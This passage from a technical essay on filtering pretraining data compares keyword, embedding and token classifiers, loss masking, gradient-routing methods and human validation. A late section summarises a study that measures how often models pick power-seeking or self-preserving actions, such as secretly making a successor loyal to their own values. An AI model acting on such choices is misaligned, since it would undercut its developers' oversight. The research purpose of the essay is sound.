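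A rulebook based on what an informed reader could learn from a text would keep these sequences, and so would any classifier trained to follow it. This is probably a small problem for most ablations. The experiments transferred a preference, which is much simpler than knowledge of how to play chess, and the students trained on large amounts of output from a single teacher. But corpora increasingly contain text written by language models. An experimenter who adds such text deliberately, for example to replace removed documents, could generate it with a model that never learned the target domain.

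### Specimens C, D and E

The word list missed the record of moves, the story about the man who tips over his king, and the programming tutorial. The embedding filter would probably catch only the tutorial. The outcomes below are again predictions.

| Specimen | Large model with the rulebook | Small classifier trained on its labels |
|---|---|---|
| C: record of moves | Flags | Flags if its training examples include bare game records |
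| D: man tips over his king | Flags if the question covers unnamed games | Probably misses without similar fiction among its examples |
| E: minimax tutorial | Flags if the rules put the piece values first | Uncertain |

C is easy for a large model, which has seen many recorded games, and the rulebook explicitly covers notation. It could still score too low because it is short. When Yu and colleagues shortened passages without changing their meaning, the models rated them as less relevant. The labelling instructions should therefore state that a few moves are enough, and the small classifier's examples should include short records as well as complete games.

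D is the best argument for using a language model to score relevance. Under the rulebook, labellers remove a story if any chess player would recognise the game, and a large model can probably recognise it from the board and the fallen king.

Training a small classifier to do this is harder, because a sample of web pages will contain very few such stories. The experimenter could have a large model rewrite chess games as fiction without any chess terms. Rewriting texts as O'Brien and colleagues did wouldn't help, because their lectures and articles kept the technical vocabulary. The training set would also need invented stories about card games and draughts, labelled "keep". Otherwise, the classifier might learn to recognise the style of machine-written fiction and miss stories by human authors.

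In E, the rule on piece values conflicts with the rule on general programming methods. A large model could follow an added rule to remove any text containing chess knowledge, and could also identify the line with the five numbers. A small classifier gives one score to the whole chunk, which is almost entirely about programming. Training it on pairs of tutorials that differ only in the piece values might teach it to detect them. It would still remove the lesson along with the numbers, unless it scored individual tokens as Rathi and Radford's classifiers do.

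## Removing documents, passages or tokens

If a filter finds two paragraphs of chess in a physicist's biography, the experimenter can delete the biography and lose a lot of physics, or keep it and leave some chess in the corpus. Rathi and Radford found that only about half of the tokens were medical in the documents that their document classifier flagged as medical. A stricter document filter would remove far more harmless text, because catching every document that was over 10% medical would require deleting more than a third of the documents in the corpus.

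### Cutting lines or passages

One compromise is to delete only the offending lines or paragraphs. *FLUX* (2026) describes a text-quality filter that rejected every web page matching a list of offensive words until its developers switched to cutting single lines. Models trained on the new corpus were the first in the project to outperform those trained on each of the two outside comparison datasets. The developers added another quality filter at the same time, so the switch may not explain the whole gain.

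Removing passages works well when the target knowledge sits in one place, such as a chess column on a newspaper page. It works less well when the target domain is mixed with other material in the same sentence, as when a biology textbook describes behaviour and feeling together. For those texts, the filter has to work on individual tokens.

### Masking the loss and replacing tokens

Rathi and Radford tested two ways to filter tokens. In *loss masking*, the text stays as it is, but the training program ignores the model's prediction error on every token labelled as target knowledge:

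$$L=-\sum_i m_i\,\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $m_i$ is 0 for target tokens and 1 for all others. The model is never trained to produce the target tokens, but it still receives them as context for the tokens that follow. For example, a filter might mask "penicillin" and "infection" in the sentence "He took penicillin for his infection, and within a week he was back at work." The model still learns to predict the rest of the sentence from those words, so it can learn that people who take penicillin for an infection tend to recover.

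*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect on purpose. The training method avoids rewarding the model for producing toxic text but leaves that text in its context, and the model gets better at recognising toxic content without producing more of it. This is useful for content moderation but bad for an ablation, because the model still learns from the text.

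*Token removal* also masks the loss, but first replaces each target token with a placeholder. The sentence becomes "He took ___ for his ___, and within a week he was back at work", which removes the link between the drug and the recovery. The drawback is that harmless words lose part of their context. Removal seems to keep out much more knowledge than masking alone. Based on the ratios Rathi and Radford report for their largest models, relearning medicine took roughly four times as many tokens after removal as after masking.

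Even so, the placeholder shows where the hidden words were and roughly how many there were, and the surrounding words show what sort of thing they described. This hardly matters to a developer who wants a model that is bad at medicine, but it could ruin a test of whether a model arrives at a concept unaided. The same symbol would appear wherever people had discussed the concept, so the model could learn how people use the words it replaced. In the consciousness experiment, the placeholder might become a word for consciousness. Deleting the tokens and closing the gap would avoid this but leave broken sentences, so deleting the whole passage is probably better for such a test.

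### Labelling single tokens

Training a token classifier takes millions of labelled tokens, too many for people to label by hand. Rathi and Radford derived their labels from the internal activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model.

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, few of which correspond to a recognisable topic on their own. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild this list from a larger set of numbers, called features, only a few of which can be active at once. This restriction tends to make each feature respond to one kind of content. In Gemma, for example, one feature responds to references to health and another to research on a particular drug.

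The autoencoder had about 16,000 features. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each, and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. Rathi and Radford then discarded features whose descriptions matched their behaviour poorly, which left 600 medical ones. They labelled tokens in two steps:

1. A token counts as medical if at least two medical features are active on it at more than four standard deviations above their average.
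2. A token next to a medical one also counts as medical if at least one medical feature is active on it at all. This step repeats until no more tokens qualify.

The second step is meant to catch phrases. In "insert the catheter", only "catheter" might pass the first step, and the second step could then add "the" and "insert". Requiring two features in the first step guards against features that respond to more than their descriptions suggest.

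Rathi and Radford then distilled these labels into a smaller classifier that could scan the whole corpus. It had to use the words on both sides of a token, since those that clarify its meaning may come after it. They trained one small language model to read text from left to right and another from right to left, joined the two models' representations of each token, and fitted a linear classifier to the joined representations. The training set had 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical.

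The final version, built from models with 224 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.894 on test documents from the web. ModernBERT-Large, the encoder that O'Brien and colleagues used for whole documents, reached 0.812. A version built from two 61-million-parameter models reached 0.880 with less than a third of ModernBERT-Large's parameters.

The 0.894 measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes of their own. It probably also overstates the precision on the corpus. The classifier's error rate was 11%, and an error rate and an F1 this close to each other imply that about half of the test tokens were medical. Suppose that only 15% of the corpus's tokens are medical and that the classifier gets 11% of each kind wrong. Its precision would be

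$$\frac{0.89\times0.15}{0.89\times0.15+0.11\times0.85}\approx 59\%$$

Someone who wants to remove chess may not find enough chess features in a small model to label tokens this way. Rathi and Radford therefore also had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, and gave every token the label of the text it came from. Token classifiers trained on these crude labels, and the filters built on them, were only slightly worse, although the gap grew with model size. A larger token classifier trained on labels from a much smaller one also beat the smaller one on the test set, whereas a larger document classifier trained in the same way did worse than the classifier that supplied its labels.

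### Token filtering against document filtering

For the main experiments, Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, increasing the amount of text in proportion to model size. A good filter should raise the loss on medical papers and leave the loss on biology papers almost unchanged. They compared document and token filtering on models with 521 million parameters, at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same increase in loss on medical papers, token filtering consistently raised the loss on biology papers less than document filtering did.

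The document classifier had the higher F1, 0.941, so the advantage comes from the smaller unit rather than from more accurate labels. Even if a half-medical document is labeled perfectly, a document-level filter must either keep its medical text or remove the rest along with it.

Rathi and Radford express the effect at larger scales as a *compute slowdown*. They take the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

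$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss}}$$

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. With document filtering, the largest model was therefore about as good on medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and with token removal it was about as good as one with 22 million.

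The figure of 7,000 seems to come from extending the unfiltered models' curve well below the smallest of them, which used roughly 1/900 of the compute of the largest. If so, a cautious reading is that the slowdown was at least 900-fold, still about 30 times the figure for document filtering. Each filter also ran at the threshold that gave its classifier the best F1, so the two may not have harmed the models' knowledge of other subjects equally. The comparison of the 521-million-parameter models is stronger evidence that filtering tokens works better than filtering documents.

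Both slowdowns grew with model size. Rathi and Radford caution that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few samples the filter misses, and their largest model is tiny by current standards. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective in models of up to 521 million parameters.

Loss masking stops the model from training on exactly the tokens that the test then scores, which makes loss a somewhat unfair measure of it, so Rathi and Radford also trained the largest models to answer questions. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no visible effect on other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded answers to open-ended health questions from the public. It judged answers after token filtering to be correct at most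 about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a weaker effect.

The models' answers about botulism illustrate the difference. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying and social media. The model trained on filtered documents still linked it to contaminated food but named the wrong microbes. The model trained with token removal described it as a product of cell division.

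Glarou and Jaggi trained their own models with both kinds of filter, as baselines for their method of suppression. Their document filter cut 20% of the corpus's tokens, and their token filter used removal. The figures show how much each filter increased the loss on correct exam answers, compared with no filtering:

| Model size | Filter | Medicine | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 521 million | Documents | +1.37 | +0.40 |
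| | Tokens (15% cut) | +2.61 | +0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | Documents | +1.27 | +0.44 |
| | Tokens (20% cut) | +3.04 | +1.01 |

Token removal raised the medical loss about twice as much as document removal did, even when it cut less text. It also raised the biology loss about twice as much, so the ratio of the two increases is almost the same for both filters. This neither confirms nor contradicts Rathi and Radford, who compared the filters' effects on biology at equal damage to medicine. A document filter strict enough to add 2.61 to the medical loss might have added more than 0.72 to the biology loss, but Glarou and Jaggi didn't train a model with one. Their results do suggest that token removal doesn't automatically spare neighbouring fields.

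### When the labels are wrong

To find out how much labelling errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of their best classifier's labels, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones went out. If the classifier is right with probability $a=0.89$ and a share $r$ of the labels is flipped, the error rate becomes

$$1-a(1-r)-(1-a)r$$

The last term covers wrong labels that a flip happens to correct. Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%.

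The experiment used models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. The slowdown followed a power law, so it shrank by about the same factor each time the error rate doubled. A few extra percentage points of error therefore sharply weaken a good filter but have little effect on a poor one.

The result is hard to apply to real classifiers because their errors aren't random. Random flips leave isolated medical words in text that the filter has otherwise masked. A chess classifier trained without fiction would miss the whole story of the man who tips over his king, and a model can learn more from a complete story than from the same number of scattered words. The same error rate could therefore do more harm in practice than in this experiment.

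Rathi and Radford claim that a bad classifier can make a good filter if its threshold is lowered. The stricter filter removes nearly all of the medical text and much of everything else, but they argue that a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what is left. In models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter thresholds gave a better trade-off between medicine and other subjects as the models grew, but they also made the models worse at everything. The experiment varied the threshold of their best classifier, so it only indirectly supports the claim about bad ones.

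A developer with compute to spare can accept losing half of all tokens, but comparing the filtered model with a twin trained on the full corpus would mostly measure the effect of having less data.

### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

If missed labels do so much damage, another approach is to train on everything and control where in the model the knowledge goes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of the network for the target domain and delete it after training. They call the method Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. Every training text falls into one of three groups:

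| Label | Reserved parameters | All other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently target | Updated | Used but not updated |
| Confidently not target | Switched off | Updated |
| Uncertain | Updated | Updated |

The method is meant to tolerate missed traces, which end up in the uncertain group. Once the reserved parameters have specialised in the domain, they contribute most to the model's predictions on any text about it, labelled or not, and so receive most of the updates. Shilov and colleagues measured update sizes in a small model and found this pattern, although it was weaker in the other parameters.

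The first experiment tested removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabeled, the model that remained after deletion predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. That share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If a filter missed the same text, the model would train on all of it in the ordinary way.

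The second experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Here the missed traces were real ones, since an article about medicine or the environment may contain a lot of biology. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The figures show how much less compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss:

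| Method | Biology | Neighbouring fields | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter: biology only | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter: neighbouring fields too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

In Rathi and Radford's terms, 95% is a 20-fold slowdown and 99% is a 100-fold slowdown. Some numbers are negative because the filtered models used the saved training time to train on other articles and so became better at them. SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and kept more of the neighbouring fields, with a modest loss of general knowledge.

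This evidence is promising, but it comes only from small models, and Shilov and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They also compared SGTM only with filters that delete whole articles. A token filter is designed to find biology inside an article about medicine, so the experiment doesn't show that SGTM would beat one. In the Spanish experiment, SGTM had no advantage in removing the language when the filter caught all the Spanish text.

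*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several domains at once by giving each its own small module. In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, switching off a module removed about as much knowledge as filtering did. When only part of the target text was labelled, switching off a module removed far more than filtering. The results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to five billion parameters, which partly answers the worry about scale. The two papers share two authors, so the second isn't a fully independent check.

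These methods may well be better than a filter for a developer, but they don't produce a clean data ablation, because the model trains on all of the target text. Uncertain text can update every parameter, and the parameters left after the reserved ones are deleted have trained alongside them and may have adapted to them. If the finished model shows a concept it supposedly never learned, the experimenter has to rule out a leak through the weights as well as the corpus. The leak in the Spanish experiment was small in relative terms, but it amounted to 965,000 tokens, which is several novels' worth of text.

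The comparison with the twin model also fails, as it does with interleaved gradient ascent, because only one of the two models has had the unusual training. The same model before deletion is a poor substitute for the twin. In the standard Wikipedia set-up, it had learned biology so inefficiently that an ordinary model would have matched it with 85% less compute. A looser version of the set-up reduced that figure to 30%, but deletion then removed less biology.

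### Specimen E

The programming tutorial on minimax search contains a whole lesson that the rulebook wants to keep and five numbers that it wants to remove. Each method gives a different result:

| Method | What remains of the lesson | What the model can still learn about chess |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the document | Nothing | Nothing |
| Delete the line with the values | Everything else, with a gap in the code | Whatever the other lines reveal |
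| Mask the loss on the five numbers | All of it | How the values affect the text after them |
| Replace the numbers with placeholders | All but the numbers | That the pieces have values |

Token removal looks like the best choice here. The model would still learn how minimax works, and training on a slightly damaged program in one tutorial would do little harm.

It works only if the classifier flags the numbers. A 5 is not a chess token in itself, and the nearby text may contain no clear chess word to mark it as one. For the same reason, labels based on autoencoder features could easily leave out the line. The training examples should therefore include chess programs in which a person has marked the values.

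Later parts of the tutorial can also reveal the values. Suppose an example shows the program winning a rook for a bishop and printing a score of +2. A reader can learn the difference in value between the two pieces from this, even with all five numbers hidden, so the filter has to remove the score as well. If the tutorial has many such examples, the experimenter might as well delete the whole tutorial, provided the corpus has other lessons on minimax that use noughts and crosses.

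## How the stages are joined

No filter that can scan a whole corpus is likely to find all five chess traces among the specimens, so an experimenter who wants to remove nearly everything has to combine several filters. A *union* removes a text if any stage flags it. A *cascade* passes only the texts flagged at one stage on to the next, and removes those that every stage flags. Two filters therefore remove more text as a union than either would alone, and less as a cascade.

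### Recall and false alarms

Suppose that stage $i$ catches a share $r_i$ of all traces and that the stages' errors are independent. Independence means that a trace which escapes one filter is no more likely than any other trace to escape the next. A trace survives a union only if every stage misses it, so the miss rates multiply. A cascade removes a trace only if every stage catches it, so the recalls multiply:

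$$R_{\text{union}}=1-\prod_i(1-r_i)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{cascade}}=\prod_i r_i$$

The same formulas give the share of harmless text that each arrangement removes, with the stages' false-alarm rates in place of their recalls.

In a corpus of a million documents with 1,000 traces, two filters might each catch 90% of the traces and wrongly flag 5% of the other documents. The union, which removes documents that either filter flags, removes 990 traces and about 97,400 other documents. The cascade, which removes only documents that both filters flag, removes 810 traces and about 2,500 other documents. Precision is 1% for the union and 24% for the cascade.

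Even if the stages' errors aren't independent, a union catches at least as much as its best stage, and a cascade catches no more than its worst. A later stage in a cascade can restore a church history that the word list wrongly flagged, but it can't catch a story that the word list missed, even with a lower threshold, because it never receives that story.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their cascade with the two sentences about pathogens and a third that identifies Albert Camus as a philosopher. The Camus sentence contains no listed term, so it stays in the corpus and the classifier never scores it. The same would happen to the story of the man who tips over his king in a chess cascade. If the careful word list came first, only one of the five traces, the opening guide, would reach the next stage. A union of the careful list, the embedding filter and a small classifier would probably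 remove the guide, the minimax tutorial and the Russian newsletter. It would probably also remove the record of moves if the classifier had been trained on bare game records, but it would probably still miss the story.

The order of the stages changes how much work the filtering takes, but not which documents are removed. A cascade starts with the stage that needs the least computation, so the slower stages check only the few documents that earlier stages flagged. In a union, the slower stages have to check every document that the others haven't flagged, which is most of the corpus.

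### When the filters miss the same texts

Errors are rarely independent, because the texts that are hard for one filter tend to be hard for the others. The effect can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 90% of the traces in a corpus are explicit mentions and 10% are implicit references, and that three filters catch these shares of them:

| Stage | Explicit (90% of traces) | Implicit (10% of traces) | All traces |
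|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 99% | 5% | 89.6% |
| Embedding filter | 90% | 50% | 86.0% |
| Model-based filter | 98% | 60% | 94.2% |
| Union of all three | 99.998% | 81% | 98.1% |
| Any two of the three | 99.7% | 32.5% | 93.0% |
| Cascade of all three | 87.3% | 1.5% | 78.7% |

Someone who knew only the figures in the last column would multiply the three average miss rates and expect the union to miss

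$$0.104\times0.140\times0.058\approx0.08\%$$

of the traces. But the calculation has to treat the two kinds of trace separately:

$$\underbrace{0.9\times(0.01\times0.10\times0.02)}_{\text{explicit}}+\underbrace{0.1\times(0.95\times0.50\times0.40)}_{\text{implicit}}\approx1.9\%$$

The union misses over 20 times as many traces as we would expect from the average rates, and nearly all of them are implicit. In a corpus with a million traces, it would miss about 18 explicit and 19,000 implicit ones.

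This affects where an experimenter should spend effort. Raising the keyword filter's recall on explicit mentions from 99% to 99.9% would leave about 16 fewer of the million traces in the corpus, while raising the model-based filter's recall on implicit references from 60% to 80% would leave 9,500 fewer. The embedding filter has the lowest recall of the three, but the residue would double without it because it catches half of the implicit references.

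The estimate of 1.9% is probably too low, because it still assumes that the filters' errors are independent within each kind of trace. Suppose half of the implicit references are records of moves and half are fiction. The embedding filter catches 90% of the records and 10% of the fiction, and the model-based filter catches 95% and 25%. Their average recalls on implicit references are still 50% and 60%, but the union of the filters now misses 32% of them instead of 19%, and 3.2% of all traces. Splitting the fiction into smaller groups could raise the figure again.

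The experimenter therefore can't work out the recall of a union from separate tests of its stages, and has to run every stage on the same labelled traces and count the traces that all of them miss. The labelled set also needs plenty of implicit references. If it contained only explicit mentions, the union in the example would appear to miss one trace in 50,000.

Filters are more likely to fail on different texts if they work in different ways. According to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), keyword matching works best on specific facts and historical events, while model-based filters can also remove abstract concepts and viewpoints. Combining two classifiers trained on the same labels helps much less, because both have learned the same mistakes.

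Using one classifier for two jobs creates a similar problem. Glarou and Jaggi use the classifier's scores to choose both which medical text to filter out and which text to use in the suppression step, which pushes the model away from medicine. As they point out, the classifier's errors affect both choices. A medical document with a low score stays in the ordinary training data, and the suppression step probably won't use it either.

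### A cascade for biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested their cascade of a word list and a classifier at a realistic scale. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens each. They changed the filter between versions and kept the rest of the training as similar as they could.

The simplest filter leaves out the classifier and removes everything the word list flags, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus. Other versions use the cascade throughout or only on the annealing data from the last part of training.

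Both tests of target knowledge use questions from WMDP, and guessing gives 25% on each. In the multiple-choice test, the model chooses among four answers. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions from this test that other models could answer from the options alone. In the completion test, the model receives each answer separately, and its choice is the answer it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length. The general knowledge score is the average of four standard tests.

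| Filter | Multiple choice | Completion | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Word list on the main corpus, cascade on the annealing data | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Cascade with the classifier's threshold at 0.5 | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |

Filtering with the word list alone lowered the completion score to chance. The multiple-choice score stayed about ten points above chance with each of the stricter filters.

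The cascade should preserve more general knowledge because the classifier returns wrongly flagged documents to the corpus. In the annealing data, it cleared about 3.9 million documents, or 4.4% of the total. In the version that applied the cascade only to the annealing data, cleared documents also replaced the removed ones.

The cascade should also leave slightly more target knowledge in the corpus than the word list alone would. It removes only documents that the word list flagged, so the classifier can only restore documents, and some of those will contain traces of that knowledge.

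The scores fit this reasoning but give it little support. The word list and the full cascade differ by 1.3 points on completion questions, or 14 questions out of 1,076, and hardly differ on multiple-choice questions. Most of the cascade's advantage in general knowledge comes from LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores vary a lot for reasons unrelated to biology. O'Brien and colleagues report two results for the unfiltered model, 47.1% and 51.9%. On the other three general tests, the average is 59.0% without a filter, 58.3% with the word list and 59.2% with the cascade.

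The results table EleutherAI published with the models gives another reason for caution. It includes versions trained on the main corpus but not yet on the annealing data. At that point, the model filtered with the word list alone had higher averages on both the target tests (29.5% against 29.1%) and the general ones (60.0% against 59.0%). Both differences later reversed. Each filter apparently had only one training run, so gaps of this size could easily be chance.

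The effect of the classifier's threshold is clearer. At 0.5, the cascade removed about a ninth as much of the main corpus as the word list alone, but achieved about three fifths of its reduction in target knowledge, averaged over the two tests. The documents that the classifier scores highest seem to carry much of the knowledge, and removing the rest requires deleting far more text for each further point of reduction. A developer might reasonably stop at 0.5, but that leaves too much target knowledge for an experiment that needs a clean ablation.

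### What the cascade cost

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering took 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model when the classifier reviewed all flagged documents, and 0.61% when it reviewed only those in the annealing data. Preparing the classifier, a one-time step, took most of this computation, so the share would probably be smaller for a larger model.

These percentages are based on arithmetic operations, but filtering took a larger share of processor time. The full filtering run used 80 Nvidia H100 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,900 processor-hours. Training one model took about 15,600 processor-hours, so filtering took 18% as much processor time as training. Scanning text with a small model probably uses these processors inefficiently unless someone has tuned the software.

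A union would have taken more compute, because the classifier would have had to read every document that the word list did not flag. Scaling up the published figures suggests that this would have required at most about 3% as many operations as training, and probably fewer, since documents with two listed terms tend to be longer than average. But at the speed of the original run, it could have taken as many processor-hours as training.

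The word list had flagged every web page in the classifier's training data, so the classifier's accuracy on the other 375 million documents is unknown. With a threshold as low as 0.0105, it might flag many of them by mistake. Before using it in a union, an experimenter would have to label some unflagged pages, retrain the classifier and choose a new threshold.

### Removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a broader filter, made only of word lists, to study whether a model behaves worse because its training text describes AI systems that behave badly. Their models were the same size as those of O'Brien and colleagues and were trained on the same main corpus. The two projects share an author.

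The filter, described as having two stages, is closer to a union of two rules. The first removes any document that contains at least one of 221 terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "LLM". The second removes any document that contains both one of 128 terms for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and one of 336 other terms, such as "dangerous", "kills" or "extinction". This second rule works like a small cascade. "Robot" and "kills" together are a better sign of a story about a machine that turns on people than either word is alone.

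The two words can be anywhere in the document, though, and some of the terms are very common. The list for the paired rule includes "goals", so the filter would remove a report on a football match between robots. The list of single terms includes "transformer", a type of neural network, so it would also remove pages about electrical transformers. Tice and colleagues chose recall over precision and consider the filter unsuitable for commercial models.

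| | O'Brien and colleagues | Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Biology that bears on weapons | AI systems, especially badly behaved ones |
| Stages | Word list, with or without a classifier | Two word rules joined as a union |
| Removed from the main corpus | 8.42% (word list only) | 9.30% |
| Removed from the data for the last part of training | 9.36% (word list) or 4.96% (cascade) | 7.88% |
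| Measured effect | Completion test: 36.3% to 24.4% (word list only) | Misaligned choices: 45% to 31%, and 40% to 22% |

A misaligned choice here is one that favours the AI's own power or survival over what its developers intended. In each of 4,174 questions, the model is told that it is an AI and chooses between two actions. For example, one question asks whether it would secretly make its successor loyal to its own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% on the first set and from 40% to 22% on the second.

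The effect is large, but it is hard to attribute to one kind of text. The filter removed neutral articles about AI along with the hostile ones, and an unknown number of documents on other subjects. The filtered model may choose better because it was trained on fewer stories about treacherous machines, or because it learned little about what an AI is. A second ablation that removed only the neutral articles would help separate these explanations.

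The filter's recall is also uncertain. Tice and colleagues adjusted the lists until they caught all 230 documents in a labelled set about misaligned AI or conflict with other non-human minds, while flagging less than 10% of the corpus. Because they used the same 230 documents to build and test the filter, its 100% recall on that set doesn't show how many documents the lists miss elsewhere.

Adding text had a greater effect than removing it. When Tice and colleagues left the corpus unfiltered and added invented documents about AIs that behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% and from 40% to 6%. Filtering as well brought only marginal gains, which largely disappeared after the models were trained further as assistants. On this evidence, a developer who wants a well-behaved model has little reason to filter, but adding text doesn't show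 researchers what the existing text contributed.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, than for general tendencies such as toxicity. The two experiments are consistent with this, but they differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

### Working towards near-complete removal

An experimenter who needs to remove almost every trace should start with a wide union of filters, which removes any text that at least one filter flags, with every threshold set low. For chess, the filters could be a list of unambiguous terms in every major language, a pattern for recorded moves, an embedding filter with varied seeds, and a classifier trained on both implicit and obvious references. Where possible, the filters should score and remove individual passages, because Rathi and Radford found that models can learn effectively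 from short stretches of text within documents.

The union will flag many harmless texts. A developer with text to spare can delete them all, but someone measuring what chess text contributes needs better precision and has to review at least some of the flagged texts. Any review turns part of the pipeline back into a cascade, which lowers recall. Suppose a reviewer in the invented example wrongly clears 2% of the explicit mentions and 20% of the implicit references that the union has flagged. The residue then rises from 1.9% to 5.3% of all traces. The loss can be larger in practice, as Chen and colleagues found when they added a prompted model as a second step.

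Review also takes a lot of computation. Having Llama 3.3 70B read the 34.5 million documents flagged by the biology word list would take nearly a fifth of the computation needed to train the model, or more if those documents are longer than average. It makes sense to review only texts with weak evidence against them, such as those with a single ambiguous word and low scores from the other filters. The reviewer should clear a text only when it is very unlikely to be a trace.

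The next step is to look for traces in the kept pile. Good places to start are the texts that scored just below a threshold, the nearest neighbours of known traces, and the remaining pages of heavily flagged websites. If the filters flagged nine out of ten pages on a site, the tenth may well be about chess too.

A missed document can help improve the keyword list, the embedding search and the classifier. If someone finds the story of the man who tips over his king, its passage about the board becomes a new seed for the embedding search, and the whole story becomes a training example for the classifier. The story may not contain any word worth adding to the keyword list, but a missed newsletter might supply the names of a dozen players and a local nickname for an opening.

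New terms and seeds can also make the filters flag texts that should stay in the corpus. If the whole minimax tutorial becomes a seed, the embedding filter will start to flag lessons about noughts and crosses, and each of those could lead someone to add more programming terms. Testing every new term and seed on a fixed set of texts that should stay would reveal this drift early. Some of the misses should go into a test set that nobody uses to improve the filters. Otherwise, the measured recall would have the same weakness as the 100% on the 230 documents about AI.

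The experimenter then runs the improved filters on the kept pile and repeats the process. The stages differ in how much computation a repeat takes. A longer word list needs only another string search, and new seeds need only a comparison with the stored vectors, but the experimenter has to run a retrained classifier on the whole kept pile again. It would therefore be sensible to update the terms and seeds several times for each new classifier.

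The process can stop when new passes find very little. If four passes find 20,000, 3,000, 400 and 60 new traces, a fifth is unlikely to be worth the computation. But the numbers would fall the same way if thousands of stories remained that no filter could detect. To find those, someone has to read a random sample of the texts that every filter passed.

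## Human validation

People do three jobs in a data ablation: they decide what the rulebook covers, check the labels that models or other people have assigned, and read a random sample of the texts that every filter passed to estimate what remains of the domain. Someone who knows the domain well should settle the rulebook, and several trained labellers can share the checking. The people who estimate what remains shouldn't know which texts the filters kept, because readers who expect a text to be clean are more likely to judge it clean.

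### When labellers disagree

An experimenter can find unclear parts of a rulebook by giving the same texts to two labellers who work separately. Suppose two people label 200 texts that scored close to a chess filter's threshold:

| | Second labeller removes | Second labeller keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller removes | 60 | 25 |
| First labeller keeps | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 160 texts, or 80%, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. The first labeller removes 42.5% of the texts and the second removes 37.5%. If they chose texts at random at these rates, they would still agree on 0.425 × 0.375 + 0.575 × 0.625 ≈ 52% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects the observed agreement, $p_o$, for the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

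$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.52}{1-0.52}\approx 0.58$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when traces are rare. If two people read the same 1,000 texts from the kept pile and each labels 15 as traces, with only five in common, they agree on 98% of the texts, mostly because both keep the same 975. Their kappa is about 0.32.

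The 40 disputed texts are more useful than the score. If 30 of them contain figures of speech, like the budget talks that "ended in stalemate", the rulebook is unclear about figures of speech and needs another example. If the disputed texts have nothing in common and the labellers change their minds on a second reading, the labellers were probably tired or careless the first time. Some disputes will remain after the labellers discuss them. In those cases, someone testing whether a model can form a concept unaided should remove every text that either labeller would remove.

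A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, because annotators can make the same mistake. Two people who have never played chess would probably both keep the story of the man who tips over his king, not knowing that this is how a player resigns.

Even professionals often disagree about relevance. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, quote Ellen Voorhees's earlier estimate that no search could usefully exceed 65% recall and 65% precision, because people agree only about that well. A classifier that scores far above this against one person's labels has partly learned that person's labeling habits.

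### Why reading the removed texts isn't enough

The texts that the filter removed are the easiest to check. If a reader finds that 400 of 500 removed texts are traces, the filter's precision is about 80%, but its recall could be almost anything. Suppose the filter removed 4,000 traces. Its recall is 80% if another 1,000 traces remain in the corpus and 4% if another 96,000 remain. The removed texts would be the same in both cases, so estimating recall requires checking a sample of the texts that the filter kept.

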